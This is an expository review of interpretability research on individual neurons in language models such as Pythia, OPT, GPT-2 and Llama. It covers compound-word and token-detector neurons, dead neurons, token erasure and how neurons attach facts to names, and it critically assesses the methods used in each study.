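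Gurnee and colleagues suggest two processes to explain this mixture. One comes from the quantization model of scaling, which Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. In this model, language models learn features roughly in order of how much each one improves prediction, and larger models learn more of them. Common compounds would improve prediction enough that even the 70-million-parameter model learns them, so extra size would make little difference.

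The other process is neuron splitting, in which a larger model replaces one general neuron with several more specific ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger model could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and online posts that use capitals for shouting. A probe for "all capitals" would then need several neurons instead of one, so the feature would look less sparse in the larger model.

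The explanation for compound words is reasonable, but the dataset is an easy test of it. All 21 compounds come from the thousand most common bigrams, which a small model is most likely to learn. Rare compounds might show a clear effect of model size. Larger models also have little room to improve if one neuron in a small model already separates a compound almost perfectly.

"About as sparse" also refers to the number of neurons, not their share of the layer. A layer has 2,048 neurons in the smallest model and 16,384 in the largest. If three neurons are enough in both, they make up one-eighth as large a share of the layer in the largest model as in the smallest.

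### How much the probes establish

The near-perfect scores depend partly on the choice of negative examples. Every negative sequence ended in a pair that contained one of the compound's words. These pairs are well suited to testing whether a neuron needs both words, but the negative examples included almost none of the unrelated n-grams that also make the neurons fire. Gurnee and colleagues call the task "easy" for this reason.

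The problem is worse in ordinary text because compounds are rarer there. One sequence in five contains the compound in the dataset, but a compound might occur only once in every 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. At that rate, a neuron that fires wrongly on one token in a thousand produces about 100 false alarms for each correct detection. A real example in the paper is a neuron for the titles of scientific papers, which had an F1 score above 0.95 even though titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings.

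The surrounding text may also help a neuron score well. Attention can bring information to the last position from any of the 24 tokens, not just the one before it. "Prime factors" is common in mathematics, while "risk factors" is more common in medicine, so a neuron that fires on "factors" in mathematical text would separate many of the sequences without detecting "prime". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations probably exist, but they discuss them as something that would help random mixtures of neurons, which scored lower than individual neurons.

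All the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, meaning that they rarely missed the compound but more often fired without it. Gurnee and colleagues note that either superposition or a neuron for a broader feature would produce this pattern. It could also result from how the probes were trained, which gave the positive and negative classes equal total weight even though there were four times as many negatives. With that imbalance, recall exceeds precision even if a probe makes errors at the same rate in both classes. For example, a probe that gets 5% of each class wrong finds 1,900 of the 2,000 true cases, for a recall of 0.95, but also accepts 400 of the 8,000 negatives, which lowers precision to 0.83. The pattern is therefore consistent with superposition but adds little evidence for it.

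Probes also can't show whether a neuron affects the model's output. To test this, researchers can set a neuron's activation to zero and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that respond to whole contexts, such as French text. Removing one French neuron from the smallest model raised the loss (the prediction error that training minimises) on French sequences by an average of 8%, compared with only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The evidence was weaker for neurons that predicted facts about people, such as their occupation, because removing individual ones had very little effect on the model's ability to classify those people. Either other neurons did the same job, or these neurons responded to a fact that the model had already computed. Both explanations are also possible for compound-word neurons, for which the study relied on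 activations and indirect evidence from the weights.

It is also hard to tell superposition from composition, in which the model represents a feature through simpler parts. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female soccer players. A model could have one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. No single neuron would predict the combined feature well, but a probe with k = 3 would. The probe scores would then look like superposition even if each neuron had one clear meaning.

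A probe that reads two neurons (k = 2) could recognise "social security" perfectly even if no single neuron in the layer does. One neuron might fire whenever the previous token is "social", and another whenever the current token is "security". The probe could then add their activations and apply a cut-off. A good score from a probe on several neurons is therefore poor evidence that any one of them detects the pair, unless researchers also examine each neuron separately.

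The three "social security" neurons pass this check fairly well, since each fires much more on the pair than on pairs with only one of its words. They also fire together. If "social security" were a union of several narrower features, such as different uses of the phrase, different neurons would probably fire in different texts. More complicated kinds of composition remain possible. For example, the three neurons could represent broad properties that happen to coincide in "social security". The variety of their other triggers makes this less likely, but that relies on a human judgement that those triggers are unrelated.

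The smallest successful k doesn't measure how many neurons the model uses. If ten neurons carry much the same information about a compound, a sparse probe may select one and leave out the other nine. Finding them all would require removing the selected neurons and probing again.

### What later studies add

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reused all 21 compound-word tasks in a collection of 113 datasets, working mainly with Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Their study shows how easy the task is, but it isn't a replication of the neuron results because they probed the residual stream instead of individual neurons. The two papers also share an author, Neel Nanda.

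Ordinary probes that could use the whole residual stream at layer 20 were almost perfect, with AUROCs between 0.998 and 1.000 on the seven compounds in a random sample of the datasets. The task is too easy to show much difference between methods or models.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. Each item, called a latent, is meant to correspond to one understandable feature. One latent separated English sequences with "living room" from the others with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sequences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. It also fired less in each of the other languages they tried than in English. The latent seems to detect an English expression, not the general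 idea of a living room. A compound-word neuron could have the same limitation, and an English-only dataset wouldn't reveal it.

Another latent, which an automatic labelling method associated with laboratory equipment, scored 0.73 on the English "living room" task and 0.65 on the French version, the highest French score among the eight latents the researchers compared. They suggest that the label may be poor, or that some other property of the test texts reveals the answer, which would fit the earlier concern about clues from context.

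*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that a linear probe can fail under superposition even when the model represents each feature as a direction. Compressing many features into fewer dimensions can leave no single weighted sum that separates inputs where a feature is present from those where it is absent. In experiments where the researchers knew the true features, linear probes recovered them very poorly once there were 10,000, with a correlation score below 0.1. A method that was given the true feature directions and searched for the few active features in each input scored at least 0.83. These results don't contradict the success with "social security", because distinguishing one compound from the other combinations in a text sample is a much smaller problem. But they suggest that adding a few neurons may not work equally well for every pair a model might represent.

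Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined how repeatable sparse probing is when used to compare sparse autoencoders. He ran the same tests five times on one autoencoder, changing only the random seed. With k = 1, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.009 in the standard version of the test, which uses five datasets, and 0.001 in the version with the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. The larger version was the most reliable measure he tried, but it still had trouble distinguishing very similar autoencoders.

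In the standard version, the choice of k also mattered. Among very similar autoencoders, the rankings at k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4, so those that did better with one latent tended to do worse with ten. Chanin tested latents, not neurons, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they suggest that comparing models at a single value of k can be misleading. Gurnee and colleagues' finding about small and large models is less vulnerable to this problem because they compared the models over a range of k, from one neuron to 256.

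## How many neurons are dead or reserved for a few tokens?

Sparse probing starts with a feature, such as "social security", and searches for neurons that detect it. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) instead recorded when every neuron fired in a family of language models and counted how many different tokens made each one fire. In the largest model, 5,351 neurons each responded to only a few tokens, usually variants of the same word. Each fired almost every time one of its few tokens appeared and almost never otherwise. In some early layers of that model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired.

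### Counting neurons that are on or off

Meta's OPT models suit this kind of count because they use ReLU, so a neuron can be counted as firing whenever its activation is greater than zero. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) introduced the models in sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Voita and colleagues, who first posted their results in 2023, studied those up to 66 billion.

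Counting these neurons takes little computing power because it only requires recording whether each neuron activates at each token. Voita and colleagues ran all their main experiments on a single graphics processor by loading one layer at a time and keeping the rest of the model in ordinary memory.

Most of the results come from a little over 5 million tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics exercises, the technology forum Hacker News, Reddit and computer code. For dead neurons, the researchers used over 20 million tokens, adding more from Wikipedia, the exercises and the code, along with European Parliament proceedings, legal texts, abstracts of medical papers and posts from the question site Stack Exchange.

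### Dead neurons

The 66-billion-parameter model has 64 layers with 36,864 neurons each, four times the number of entries in its residual stream. In a layer where more than 70% of neurons are dead, over 25,800 neurons stayed at zero for all 20 million tokens, so deleting them would not change any of the model's predictions on that text.

All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons fired less often. Within a model, live neurons fired least often in the layers with the most dead neurons.

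Voita and colleagues consider two explanations. The neurons may be unable to fire on any text, or they may respond to patterns so rare that none occurred in the sample. Twenty million tokens is a small sample for ruling out rare patterns, since OPT's training data contained about 180 billion, or 9,000 times as many. A neuron that fires at random, on average once in every 20 million tokens, has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of that size, yet it would fire about 9,000 times over the whole training set. A detector for a string that occurs once in every 100 million tokens would look dead in about four out of five samples of this size.

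The link between dead neurons and neurons that rarely fire also fits this explanation. If a layer has many neurons that fire once in a million tokens, it probably has others that fire once in a hundred million.

Neurons can also be truly dead. Training uses the prediction error to adjust a ReLU neuron's input weights only when the neuron is on, because a neuron that is off doesn't affect the error. If the neuron's weighted sum becomes negative on all the training text, these adjustments stop, and it may never turn on again unless its inputs change.

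Voita and colleagues didn't separate the two cases, because they think either supports their view of early layers. On this view, early layers represent shallow patterns such as particular words, and a large model has enough neurons to reserve some for individual patterns. Later layers represent finer distinctions of meaning, which are too numerous to have their own neurons, so each must be spread over many. Neurons for very rare patterns would be good evidence for this view, but neurons that can never fire would be weaker evidence, because they would show only that the layer has more capacity than it uses.

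The account also works better for single tokens than for pairs. OPT's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the first half of the largest model in the study has about 1.2 million neurons, or more than 20 per token. But there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, and even if only a small fraction of them matter, there could easily be too few neurons to reserve one for each.

### What counts as a token detector

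Voita and colleagues used three steps to decide whether a live neuron was a token detector:

1. Keep the neuron if as few as one to five tokens account for at least 95% of its firings.
2. List the tokens on which it fires at least 95% of the time they occur.
3. Count it as a token detector if the listed tokens together account for at least 95% of its firings.

They left out the marker at the start of every text, because many neurons fire mostly on that marker.

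Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times: 600 times on "weather", 370 on "Weather" and 30 on other tokens. Two tokens account for 97% of its firings, so it passes step 1. If "weather" occurs 610 times in the text and "Weather" 375 times, the neuron fires on more than 98% of the occurrences of each, so it is a token detector. But if "Weather" occurs 500 times, the neuron fires on only 74% of them, and step 2 removes that token. The remaining token, "weather", accounts for only 60% of the firings, so the neuron fails step 3.

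In the terms used for sparse probes, step 2 requires a recall of at least 0.95 for each token, and step 3 requires a precision of at least 0.95 for the group. These thresholds are harder to meet in ordinary text than in the compound-word dataset, because ordinary text also contains the neuron's unrelated triggers.

A neuron that detected only "social security" would not count as a token detector. It would pass step 1, because it would fire only on the token "security". But it would fail step 2, because it would stay off whenever "security" followed any other word, such as "national".

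In the largest models, a substantial proportion of the live neurons in the first half passed step 1. Any of these that weren't token detectors must have fired on only some occurrences of their main tokens, so their firing also depended on context. This group would include pair detectors, but also neurons that respond to a token only in, say, computer code.

### 5,351 detectors among 2.4 million neurons

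Voita and colleagues give a few examples from the 66-billion-parameter model. One neuron in layer 5 detects "weather" with or without a capital letter and with or without a space before it. One in layer 10 detects "he", "him" and "himself" in eight forms. Another in the same layer detects "school", "schools", "schooling" and the fragment "chool". A neuron can detect more than five tokens because step 1 only requires five or fewer to account for most of its firings, and rare variants add little to the total.

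These neurons perform part of detokenization without combining tokens. The tokenizer gives "School" and " school" separate vocabulary entries, and a neuron that fires on both treats them as the same word.

With 64 layers of 36,864 neurons, the model has about 2.36 million neurons. One detector in layer 10 is number 35,511, which is consistent with that layer size. The 5,351 token detectors are about 0.23% of the total. Excluding dead neurons raises that share, but not by much. If 70% of the neurons in every early layer were dead and all the detectors were in those layers, the detectors would still be only about 1.5% of the live neurons there.

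The study shows that a large model reserves thousands of neurons for particular words, but it doesn't show that a typical early neuron is reserved this way. The survey *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes most of the neurons in the study as firing on many n-grams. This is relevant to the apparent conflict with Pythia, where neurons for compound words had many unrelated triggers.

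In the largest model, the detectors in any one layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, while those in all layers together covered over 10,000, or about a fifth of the vocabulary. Most of the tokens detected in a layer had no detector in any earlier layer. Voita and colleagues conclude that the layers behave like an ensemble, each handling a different part of the vocabulary, rather than a sequence in which each refines the previous layer's work.

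However, low overlap could arise by chance. If 20 layers each picked 600 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, their 12,000 picks would still cover about 10,700 different tokens. The result rules out layers that keep detecting the same few tokens, but it doesn't show that training divides the vocabulary among layers. If training does divide it, one possible reason is that most of these neurons write against the token they detect, which could make it harder for later layers to detect it again.

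Larger models have more token detectors. In the smaller models, the number of detectors rises and then falls across the layers, while models with 13 billion parameters or more have many from the first layer on. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models reason in more complicated ways and in more distinct stages, but a count of neurons that recognise words is little evidence for that.

### Pairs and triples

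In an appendix, Voita and colleagues extend the analysis to bigrams and trigrams (runs of two and three tokens). For bigrams, they looked only at how many different bigrams account for 95% of a neuron's firings. The number was smaller in larger models. They didn't count the neurons that respond only to pairs such as "social security".

Voita and colleagues counted trigram detectors with a looser first step that allows up to 50 trigrams instead of five tokens, but kept the other two steps and the 95% thresholds the same. The appendix plots the counts by layer but doesn't give totals. Larger models had more trigram detectors, and each layer mostly covered trigrams that earlier layers didn't. The gap between large and small models was wider than for single tokens, with a sharp jump in the number of covered trigrams at 30 billion parameters. Voita and colleagues take the jump as a sign that larger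 models can represent new families of features.

A neuron can meet this definition without responding to trigrams at all. If a neuron detects a single rare token that occurs 40 times in the sample, it fires on at most 40 different trigrams, so it counts as a trigram detector even if the two earlier tokens make no difference to it. Many tokens are this rare. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token occurs 100 times on average in 5 million tokens of text, and most occur much less often than that.

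A neuron can also meet all three conditions just because it rarely fires. If it fires only 30 times, each time on a trigram that occurs nowhere else in the sample, it passes regardless of what it responds to. Neurons in larger models fire less often, so this could explain part of the jump at 30 billion parameters, unless the researchers also required a minimum number of firings. A better test would replace one of the earlier tokens in contexts where the neuron fires and check whether it stops firing.

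The single-token count is less vulnerable, because a token usually occurs in many contexts and a detector has to fire in nearly all of them.

### The 350-million-parameter exception

The OPT model with 350 million parameters doesn't follow this pattern. It has no dead neurons, and its neurons don't have the small sets of triggers found in the other models.

It also differs in design. In the other models, each MLP layer reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original. In the 350-million-parameter model, the rescaling comes after the addition. If $\gamma$ is the rescaling function, the two designs are

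$$h' = h + \text{MLP}(\gamma(h)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h' = \gamma\big(h + \text{MLP}(h)\big)$$

The attention layers differ in the same way. Voita and colleagues conclude that small implementation details can strongly affect how interpretable a model's neurons are. That is plausible, but they don't explain why the order would matter, and one exception can't establish the cause. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in where the rescaling happens.

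The exception uses ReLU and belongs to the same family as the other models but lacks the dead neurons, which is also a reason for caution about generalizing to other model families.

### Single-token neurons in GPT-2

Voita and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other activation functions. For example, the term "dead" is less meaningful in GPT-2 or Pythia, because their GELU neurons may affect the model's predictions even if their output is never positive.

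Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found neurons for single tokens in GPT-2. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, they compared five copies of the same model, each trained from different random starting weights. They reasoned that neurons that appear in every copy are more likely to have a clear meaning.

For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They averaged these correlations and subtracted a baseline, calculated the same way after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer. They called a neuron universal if the difference was more than 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

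To sort the universal neurons into families, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues tested hundreds of simple explanations, such as "the current token contains a digit". They scored each explanation by how much of the variation in the neuron's activation it removed:

$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's activation, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $y$ is 1 at tokens that fit the explanation and 0 elsewhere, and $\beta$ is the share of tokens that fit. A neuron with an activation of 2 at every "on" and 0 everywhere else would score 1 for the explanation "the token is 'on'". An explanation unrelated to the neuron would score about 0. The score uses the size of the activation, so it doesn't require deciding when a GELU neuron is off.

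Unigram neurons were the most common family. Each fires almost every time one particular word or word fragment occurs and almost never otherwise. Most of them were in the first two layers. They are GPT-2's closest equivalent to OPT's token detectors, although the definitions differ. In one subgroup, each neuron fires most strongly on a single letter and less strongly on tokens that start with it, and 18 of the 26 letters had universal neurons of this kind.

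Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues suggest that neurons that recognise a token act as an extension of its embedding, which already identifies the token but doesn't have enough room for all the information the model uses about it. The word "on", for example, has four tokens, depending on whether it is capitalised and whether a space comes before it. Some neurons respond to these variants differently, according to whether "on" is a whole word, the start of a word or the middle of one.

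Many unigram neurons had near duplicates in the same model. The duplicates might make independent errors that average out, or they might respond to the same common token but have different rare triggers. Very few had nearly identical weights, which fits both explanations better than simple copying. If their rare triggers differ, some neurons that look reserved for one token also respond to rarer triggers.

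The study also found neurons that depend only on the previous token, mostly in layers 4 to 6. One fires if the previous token contains a comma. A neuron like this could supply half the evidence a pair detector needs. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues also confirmed a finding from OPT that some neurons are positional, meaning they fire according to a token's position in the text, regardless of which token it is.

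Universal neurons usually had large negative biases and low firing rates, as one would expect of neurons that respond only to specific inputs. But the study doesn't report a total for single-token neurons in GPT-2. Its families include only neurons that recur across copies, so they omit any token detector that appeared in just one copy.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five small GPT-2 models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Setting a layer's universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more in the first layer than in any other. Unigram neurons are common in that layer and may cause some of the effect, but the researchers didn't test individual neuron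 families.

Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the non-universal neurons, about 94% of the total, had very little effect. That would mean GPT-2 hardly uses most of its MLP neurons. The claim is surprising and needs replication before researchers rely on it heavily.

### Gated models and other definitions of "off"

Single-token neurons also occur in models with gated neurons. The blog post *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B* cites one in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that fires strongly on "Android". This example doesn't show how common such neurons are or whether this one also fires on anything else.

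*Sharing Matters* (2024) classified neurons as activated or not on a task that tests factual knowledge. Fewer than 10% of the non-activated neurons stayed inactive in every example. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 70% in OPT's sparsest layers, because OPT's figure is a share of all the neurons in a layer, not just the non-activated ones. The *Sharing Matters* figure also comes from a single task rather than a varied corpus.

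### Rare-token neurons

*Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) uses the term "rare-token neurons" for neurons that strongly affect how well a model predicts rare tokens, regardless of what makes those neurons fire. They are easy to confuse with neurons that detect rare words.

They examined the last MLP layer of several Pythia and GPT-2 models. For each neuron $i$, they replaced its activation $n_i$ with its average $\bar{n}_i$, which changes the final residual stream vector $x$ to

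$$\tilde{x}^{(i)} = x + (\bar{n}_i - n_i)\,w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$$

where $w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$ holds the neuron's output weights. They then measured the average size of the change in prediction error on rare tokens. "Rare" meant below the 15th percentile of token frequency, after they had removed the very rarest tokens because those gave inconsistent results.

About 1% of the neurons had much more influence than the rest. When the researchers ranked all the neurons by influence, most of the high-ranking ones followed a smooth curve, but this group lay above it. No such group appeared for common tokens. The same researchers' earlier paper, *Emergent Specialization* (2025), put the group at 1.7% of the last layer in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, but it defined "rare" more broadly, to include the less frequent half of the vocabulary. By contrast, 87.4% of the neurons had a negligible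 effect.

These percentages can't be added to or compared with the share of token detectors in OPT. Token detectors, which are mostly in early layers, respond to the current token, whereas rare-token neurons in the last layer affect the prediction of the next one. A neuron could fire on every token in a text and still belong to the influential 1%. The measure also ignores the direction of the change, so a neuron that makes rare tokens harder to predict counts as much as one that makes them easier to predict.

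The influential neurons also tended to fire together, although the effect was moderate. Liu and colleagues calculated how many independent patterns account for 95% of the variation in a group's activations. This number was 72% to 81% of the group's size for the influential neurons, compared with 82% to 90% for randomly chosen neurons.

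## What do these neurons write when they fire?

When a neuron fires, it adds its output weights to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. In OPT, most token detectors lower the score of the token that triggered them and raise the scores of words likely to come next. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, Llama models lose information about the separate tokens, but it's unclear which neurons cause this. Early MLP layers also add knowledge about names, such as which sport an athlete plays, but many neurons across several layers seem to contribute.

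### Reading output weights as tokens

Researchers usually interpret a neuron's output by projecting it onto the vocabulary. The unembedding matrix has a vector $u_t$ for each token $t$, and the model's score for that token is the dot product of $u_t$ with the final residual stream. A neuron with activation $a$ and output weights $v$ therefore changes the score directly by about

$$a\,(v \cdot u_t)$$

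ignoring the rescaling before the last step. Sorting the vocabulary by $v \cdot u_t$ puts the tokens that a positive activation promotes at the top and the ones it suppresses at the bottom.

Projecting a neuron's output onto the vocabulary shows only its direct effect on the prediction. A neuron in the last layer has no other effect, but an early neuron's output is also input to every later layer. For example, an early neuron could write a direction that means "the phrase 'social security' just ended". That direction might not raise any token's score by itself, but a later layer could use it to predict "benefits". The projection would then show a meaningless list of tokens, even though the neuron has a clear function.

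Early layers are easier to read in models that use the same matrix for embeddings and unembeddings. The early residual stream still consists largely of token embeddings, so in these models the vocabulary vectors describe it too. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) considered this when choosing layers for *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. They studied layers 18 and 22 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and also layer 4 of a small Gemma 2 model, which uses one matrix for both.

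Researchers used the vocabulary to split each neuron's input weights into several directions, described each direction in words, and tested whether text that fitted the description made the neuron fire more. In Gemma 2, 46% of the directions passed in layer 4 and 47% in layer 18, compared with 17% and 24% for a random baseline. The test covered what neurons read, not what they write, but it suggests that the vocabulary can be a usable guide to early layers when the embedding and unembedding matrices are the same.

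### Token detectors that suppress their own token

Voita and colleagues projected the output weights of OPT's token detectors and looked at both ends of the list. Earlier work had looked only at the top. Two detectors from the 66-billion-parameter model show the pattern:

| Detected word | Layer | Among the most promoted | Among the most suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "title" | 1 | "holder", "Shot", "sponsor" | "title", "titles" |
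| "weather" | 5 | "patterns", "conditions", "proof" | "weather", "Weather", "bart", "antry" |

The promoted tokens are plausible continuations, as in "title holder", "weather patterns" and "weatherproof". The suppressed tokens include the ones that make the neuron fire. Over 80% of the 5,351 token detectors suppressed the tokens that triggered them. About half would do so if their output weights pointed in random directions, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

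The triggers weren't always the most suppressed tokens. The "weather" neuron suppressed the fragments "bart" and "antry", which have no obvious connection to the word, slightly more than any form of "weather". The projection is evidently noisy in a layer this early.

Before this work, researchers generally assumed that the current token's identity became a smaller part of the residual stream as later layers added information useful for predicting the next token. Suppose the residual stream at "weather" starts with a component of size 1 in the "weather" direction, and later layers add unrelated material, bringing the whole vector to length 10. The "weather" component is now a tenth of the total length, but it still has size 1, and a probe could find it. If a detector instead writes −0.8 in that direction, only 0.2 is left, regardless of how much the other layers add. Voita and colleagues argue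 that OPT subtracts the current token's identity in this way, and they believed they had found the first example of a mechanism specialised in removing information from the residual stream.

One reason to remove the token's embedding is that it can interfere with the prediction. In a model that uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score the next token, any "weather" embedding left after the last layer raises the score for "weather" as the next token, but text seldom repeats a word immediately.

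However, a neuron can lower the score for a repeated token without removing the token's identity. To remove "weather" from an early layer, a neuron has to write in the direction opposite to the token's embedding, whereas the projection compares the neuron's output weights with the token's unembedding. If the model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, a neuron could suppress a repeat of "weather" and leave most of the information about the current token in place. A direct test would be to switch off the detectors and check whether a probe then identifies the current token more accurately in later layers.

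### Token erasure at the end of a word

Feucht and colleagues used probes to track how much information about nearby tokens remains in the residual stream. They studied Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, whose vocabularies have about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Using 428,000 tokens of text from the Pile, they trained each probe to identify a nearby token, out of the whole vocabulary, from the vector at one position. Every layer had a separate probe for each of five targets, which were the current token, the three before it and the next one.

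In ordinary text, the probes gradually got worse at identifying the current and previous tokens in later layers. At the last token of a multi-token name, the drop was much sharper and came in the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, both "Star" and "Wars" would quickly become hard to recover. In Llama 2, the effect appeared in 5,063 prompts about named subjects that the model completed correctly, and at 80,606 last tokens of multi-token words from Wikipedia. Llama 3 showed a similar pattern.

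The drop was weaker at the first and middle tokens of a name. When the name was a single token, the probes still recovered the token before it nearly 100% of the time. This fits the idea that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name. Feucht and colleagues also checked whether the probes had been trained on too few names, but found that the names and the other test sequences occurred in the training text at similar rates.

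The information may still be present when a probe fails to find it. These probes were trained on ordinary text, where most tokens don't end a multi-token name. If the model moves the information into a different direction only at the last token of a name, the probes could miss it. Probes trained only on the last tokens of words and names would be a better test. Even if the information is gone at "Wars", the model can still attend to the earlier position of "Star".

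Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for whether the model treats a run of tokens as a unit. For a run of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$\psi = \frac{D_{\text{last}} + D_{\text{inside}} - D_{\text{outside}}}{2n+1}$$

Each $D$ measures the drop between layers 1 and 9 in the probability that the probes assign to the correct token. $D_{\text{last}}$ is the drop for the run's last token, probed at its own position. The other two come from probing every position in the run for the tokens one and two places back. $D_{\text{inside}}$ adds up the drops for tokens that belong to the run, and $D_{\text{outside}}$ adds up those for tokens that come before it. A run therefore scores highly if information about its own tokens fades but information about the preceding text doesn't. Llama 2 splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". The run "g" plus "ary" scores lower because information about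 "Cal", which is outside the run, fades too.

To read out what they call the model's implicit vocabulary, the researchers scored every run of tokens in a document, then repeatedly picked the highest-scoring run that didn't overlap with one already picked. They kept the multi-token runs that appeared more than once in 500 Wikipedia articles, which gave about 1,800 for Llama 2 and 900 for Llama 3. Multi-token words and named entities made up 44.9% of the Llama 2 list but only 5% of the Llama 3 list, which included longer phrases such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". Llama 3's larger vocabulary leaves fewer words for the model to rebuild, which may explain part of the difference.

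The method finds only a small part of any such vocabulary. For Llama 2, it recovered less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. No list of the model's true units exists to check the results against, so an odd entry could be a real unit in the model or a mistake by the method.

These results describe the whole residual stream, so they don't identify which neurons erase the tokens, or even show that neurons do it. OPT's token detectors don't explain why erasure happens mainly at the end of a multi-token unit, because they fire wherever their token occurs. A detector for "Wars" would suppress that token equally after "Star" and after any other word. The explanation requires something that responds to the combination, such as a pair detector that writes against both of its tokens.

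### Gated neurons that strengthen what they detect

In newer models with gated neurons, the weights point the other way. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares what neurons read with what they write in 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. It classifies a neuron as some form of enrichment neuron, which adds more of what it detects, if the cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ is above 0.5, and as some form of depletion neuron, which removes what it detects, if the cosine is below −0.5. It calls either type "conditional" if the gate reads a direction unrelated to the output.

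In all 12 models, the median cosine was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the final layers. The first layer varied more between models. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, about a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction that they also read, and the share reached half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons.

A conditional enrichment neuron could in principle detect a token pair. If its gate responded to "social" as the previous token and its other input responded to "security" as the current one, it would strengthen "security" only after "social". Gerstner and Schütze didn't show that early neurons work this way, since the individual neurons they examined were all in the last few layers.

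They contrast their result with GPT-2, where neurons with opposing input and output weights are mostly in earlier layers, and with OPT's self-suppressing detectors. They conclude that gated models have quite a different internal structure. The GPT-2 comparison supports this fairly directly because it also uses weights. The OPT comparison is weaker because token detectors are only a tiny share of OPT's neurons, while the median covers every neuron in a layer. A Llama layer could have hundreds of detectors that suppress their own tokens and still have a positive median.

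The weights also show a neuron's effect only when its gate reading is positive. For example, a neuron whose input and output weights point the same way might have an input reading of 2. If the gate reading is 1, Swish turns it into 0.73, and the neuron strengthens what it reads by adding 1.46 units of its output direction. If the gate reading is −1, Swish turns it into −0.27, and the neuron weakens what it reads by subtracting 0.54 units.

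*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) measured the combined effect of these small subtractions in ten gated models, in layers from about one eighth to five eighths of the way through. In those layers, 53% to 91% of the neurons had input and output weights that pointed at least slightly the same way, but 62% to 83% of the gates were closed at any given token. As a result, an MLP layer wrote against the average direction in its input by 15% to 46% of its size. Individual directions varied widely, and between a fifth and a third of them grew stronger.

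The 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, which has no gates, didn't show this overall weakening. Its ReLU neurons write nothing when they are off, so the suppression in OPT has to come from neurons that fire. In gated models, much of the weakening comes from neurons that look switched off.

This weakening probably doesn't explain token erasure, which is much more selective and is strongest at the last token of a word or name. The weakening applies to almost anything in the residual stream. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that it affected information copied from another token at least as much as what the previous layer had just written at the same position.

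### Attaching facts to a name

An enrichment neuron's output always differs from its input, so the neuron may add information related to what it detected. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". Similarly, a detector for "Eiffel Tower" could write "in Paris" as soon as the name is complete, before any question about the tower's location appears in the text.

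In a 2023 series of posts called "Fact Finding", a Google DeepMind team including Neel Nanda studied this in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using the names of 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. They built a linear classifier from the model's own weights to read the athlete's sport from the residual stream at the last token of the name. The classifier was about 90% accurate by layer 6. Its accuracy fell only slightly when the input was just the name, so the model seems to look up the sport whether or not the text mentions sport.

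The researchers then simplified the model to see which parts it needed. Attention in the first two layers brings the earlier name tokens to the last one, and the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn the combination into a representation that makes the sport easy to read. With attention disabled from layer 2 onwards and no text before the name, the classifier still reached 85% accuracy at layer 6. This is good evidence that early MLP layers attach facts to names.

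This evidence covers only one kind of fact in one model. The team also kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, which may have included some lucky guesses. Looking up the sport is also only part of answering a question about it. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that several independent mechanisms add up to produce the final answer.

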